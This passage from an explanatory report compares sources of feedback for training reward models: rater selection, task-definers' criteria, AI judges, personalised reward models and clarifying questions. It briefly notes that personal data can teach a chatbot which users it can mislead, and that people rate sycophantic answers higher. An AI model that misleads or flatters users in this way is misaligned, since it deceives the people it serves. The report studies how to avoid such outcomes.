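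Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, also consider what a system gives up by asking a question. In their main example, a system recommends conferences to a PhD student and can ask one of three professors which kind of paper is more relevant. One professor answers at random, one almost at random, and one is nearly always right. The system can't make a recommendation on a day it spends asking. It assigns a probability to each possible combination of paper values and conference programmes, updates these probabilities after every answer, and simulates what might happen next to decide whether to ask again.

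Across 20 versions of the problem, this approach earned more than asking questions for a fixed period and then stopping. The system needed to choose which professor to ask. When it could only decide when to ask, and a random professor answered, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

The most reliable rater is not always the most informative. In the model above, the information that one comparison provides about the score gap is

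$$\beta_j^2\,p(1-p)$$

where p is the probability that the rater prefers the better answer. If the gap is 1, a rater with β_j at 3 provides about twice as much information as one with β_j at 1. If the gap is 3, the less reliable rater provides about 40 times as much. The more reliable rater would pick the better answer nearly every time whether the gap was 2, 3 or 5, while the other's occasional mistakes show how large it is. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes a method that chooses raters by the expected value of their information.

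Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied rater selection to a language model, using conversations from PRISM. They sorted participants into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, then estimated each group's reliability on each topic. With a budget of 5,000 ratings, they trained reward models and used each one to pick the best of two to four answers to a question. The table shows the average score out of 100 that participants had given the chosen answers.

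| What the algorithm selected | Ratings in batches of 50 | Ratings in batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and raters | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Raters only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random choice) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Selecting both helped by half a point to one point. Selecting only raters helped slightly in one test and did slightly worse than random choice in the other. PRISM's participants rated only their own conversations, so when the algorithm chose another group, the ratings presumably came from the fitted preference model. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a stranger from a reliable group would judge better than the person who wrote the prompt.

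These methods also assume one correct ranking of the answers. Freedman and colleagues state that their teachers want the same thing and differ only in expertise or in what they know about the problem. If 70% of people want a plain summary of a report, a statistician who always picks the technical one would look very unreliable, and the developer would stop asking the users it serves worst.

### Telling raters what the task-definer wants

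Outsiders would need to guess less if the person who set the task told them more. The tenant could add a note to her prompt, such as "I want to renew my lease in May, so keep it friendly". This might take her half a minute, and a labeller could then rank several answers with the note in mind. But strangers would learn about her lease, and the benefit is uncertain, since added context barely raised agreement among Malaviya and colleagues' crowdworkers. The note must also be included in the reward model's input, or the model will average her wishes with those of everyone who sends the same prompt.

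The person who sets the task could instead write the criteria and let others apply them. For example, she might ask for an email under 100 words that keeps every date and makes no threats. A labeller or an AI judge can check these points quickly without knowing why they matter. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes AI judges that receive the human annotators' guidelines, up to eight worked examples, and a description of each comparison that includes the qualities a good answer should have. A developer could let the person who sets the task describe those qualities.

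Applying written criteria seems easier than writing down everything that matters. The AI judge in *Personalized RewardBench* applied users' rubrics much as people did, but the tenant may not think to write "don't mention my flatmate" until she reads a draft that does. She should therefore be able to revise her criteria after seeing a few answers.

### Checking cheap ratings against a few good ones

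To choose between labellers and an AI judge, a developer can compare both with a small number of ratings it trusts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes such a test for projects that can afford only one expert. The expert rates some of the items, and the researcher checks whether a language model or a non-expert matches those ratings more closely. Whichever is closer then rates the rest. The same procedure works with task-definers in the expert's place, and would show whether labellers or the AI judge can better guess their intent.

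The best choice of rater may depend on the subject. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compared models with human experts on five datasets from three specialised fields and found that the models performed worse. Longer reasoning helped little and sometimes made the models worse, but having several models discuss each item improved their accuracy.

Task-definers' ratings can also correct a larger set of cheaper ones. Suppose labellers have judged thousands of pairs of answers from two models, and task-definers have judged 200 of the same pairs. The developer can measure how the two groups differ on the shared pairs and adjust the labellers' overall result accordingly. With the best adjustment, n ratings by task-definers are then worth about

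$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

ratings, where ρ is the correlation between the two groups' verdicts. If each model wins about half the time and the groups agree on 75% of pairs, ρ is 0.5 and the 200 ratings are worth about 267. If they agree on 95%, ρ is 0.9 and the ratings are worth about 1,050. Labellers' ratings therefore add the least where labellers are worst at judging what users want.

### Reward models that adapt to the user

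A personalised reward model receives information about the person as well as the prompt, so it can score the same answer differently for different people. In one version that Liu, Shi and Sun review, the probability of preferring y₁ is

$$\sigma\big(v^\top \Theta\,[\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)]\big)$$

The vector v describes the person, φ describes an answer in its context, and the matrix Θ specifies how strongly each kind of person values each feature. Technical language might lower a summary's score by 2 for the hospital manager and raise it by 2 for the statistician. Each would then have an 88% chance of preferring the summary in the style that suits them. Poddar and colleagues (2024) instead learn a hidden variable for each user, as Freedman and colleagues describe it, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which personal traits matter.

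A more modest approach corrects only for how people use a rating scale. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) predicts each PRISM participant's scores by stretching and shifting the reward model's scores to fit that person. Since a few ratings give only a rough idea of someone's habits, Raj moves each estimate towards the average, keeping this share of the person's difference from it:

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

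Here τ² is how much people really differ, and V is the uncertainty about this person. If this person's scores seem to run 20 points above average, and τ² and V are both 100, Raj would add 10 points. With four times as many ratings, V would fall to 25 and the correction would grow to 16 points.

This reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. But it left the ranking of answers unchanged for almost everyone, so it cannot give the statistician a different summary. Raj also found that age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English explained almost none of the differences between people. A developer would therefore need ratings from each person, which new users have not yet provided.

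Some systems infer what they need to know about users from their behaviour. *ExPerT* (2026) describes one that estimates a user's expertise from the query and from how the user types. Participants were generally more satisfied with answers tailored to this estimate than with untailored ones, and many rated them about as highly as answers tailored to the expertise they had reported themselves. Users of such a system don't have to describe themselves, but the system has to monitor their keystrokes.

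With all these methods, personal information can also make a reward model less accurate or teach a chatbot which users it can mislead, as described earlier.

### Asking the user

A chatbot can also ask what someone wants before it answers. In the earlier report example, 70% of users want a plain summary. Suppose the right summary is worth 1 to a user and the wrong one 0, and that asking "Is this for specialists?" always leads to the right summary but takes time and patience worth 0.1. Asking is then worth 0.9, while writing a plain summary immediately is worth 0.7 on average. If 95% of users wanted a plain summary, writing one immediately would be worth 0.95, which is more than asking.

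Ordinary preference data would still teach the model not to ask. The 70% who want plain language would rather have the summary at once, and only the other 30% would choose the question, even though asking has the higher average value. The dinner recipe example has the same problem, which arises even when all task-definers rate their own prompts and make no mistakes.

Developers can collect scores for whole conversations instead of choices between first replies. They could have the model ask a clarifying question in a random half of conversations, then compare how satisfied users are with the final result. The ratings should come at the end, because Meta found that thumbs-up clicks understate the value of the questions. Clarifying questions also reveal less private information than a stored profile, but each one takes up the user's time.

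### Matching sources to tasks

The table lists suggested starting points for developers working on different kinds of task. The evidence behind it varies in strength, and few of the studies compared the sources of feedback directly.

| Kind of task | Source of feedback to try first | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing, where length and tone matter | Task-definers, or labellers with a note from them | Annotators disagreed most often about length and detail, and Google's query owners needed 21% fewer ratings in the fairest test | Users give few ratings, and notes can expose private details |
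| Sorting texts into agreed categories | Several labellers, weighted by reliability | Ghiasvand and colleagues gained 2.9 points over the best alternative | A shared misreading remains |
| Specialist work | Experts applying the task-definer's criteria | Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed tests, and models fell short of experts in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* | Expensive, and experts often disagree |
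| Purchases and other decisions with a clear outcome | Task-definers, once they know the outcome | Shoppers' ratings of one chatbot fell from 3.74 to 2.65 after they learned what they had bought | Slow, unless the developer simulates the outcome |
| Advice about personal conflicts | Task-definers' later judgement, plus outsiders told to put truthfulness first | People rated sycophantic answers 9% higher | Nobody has tested this combination |
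| Large numbers of routine comparisons | An AI judge, checked against task-definers | GPT-4 matched Bing searchers' preferences better than crowd workers did | One wrong guess affects every rating |
| Requests that affect other people | Task-definers for what they mean, a representative group for what the model should do | In PRISM, the choice of raters changed which models ranked highest | Someone still has to weigh the two verdicts |
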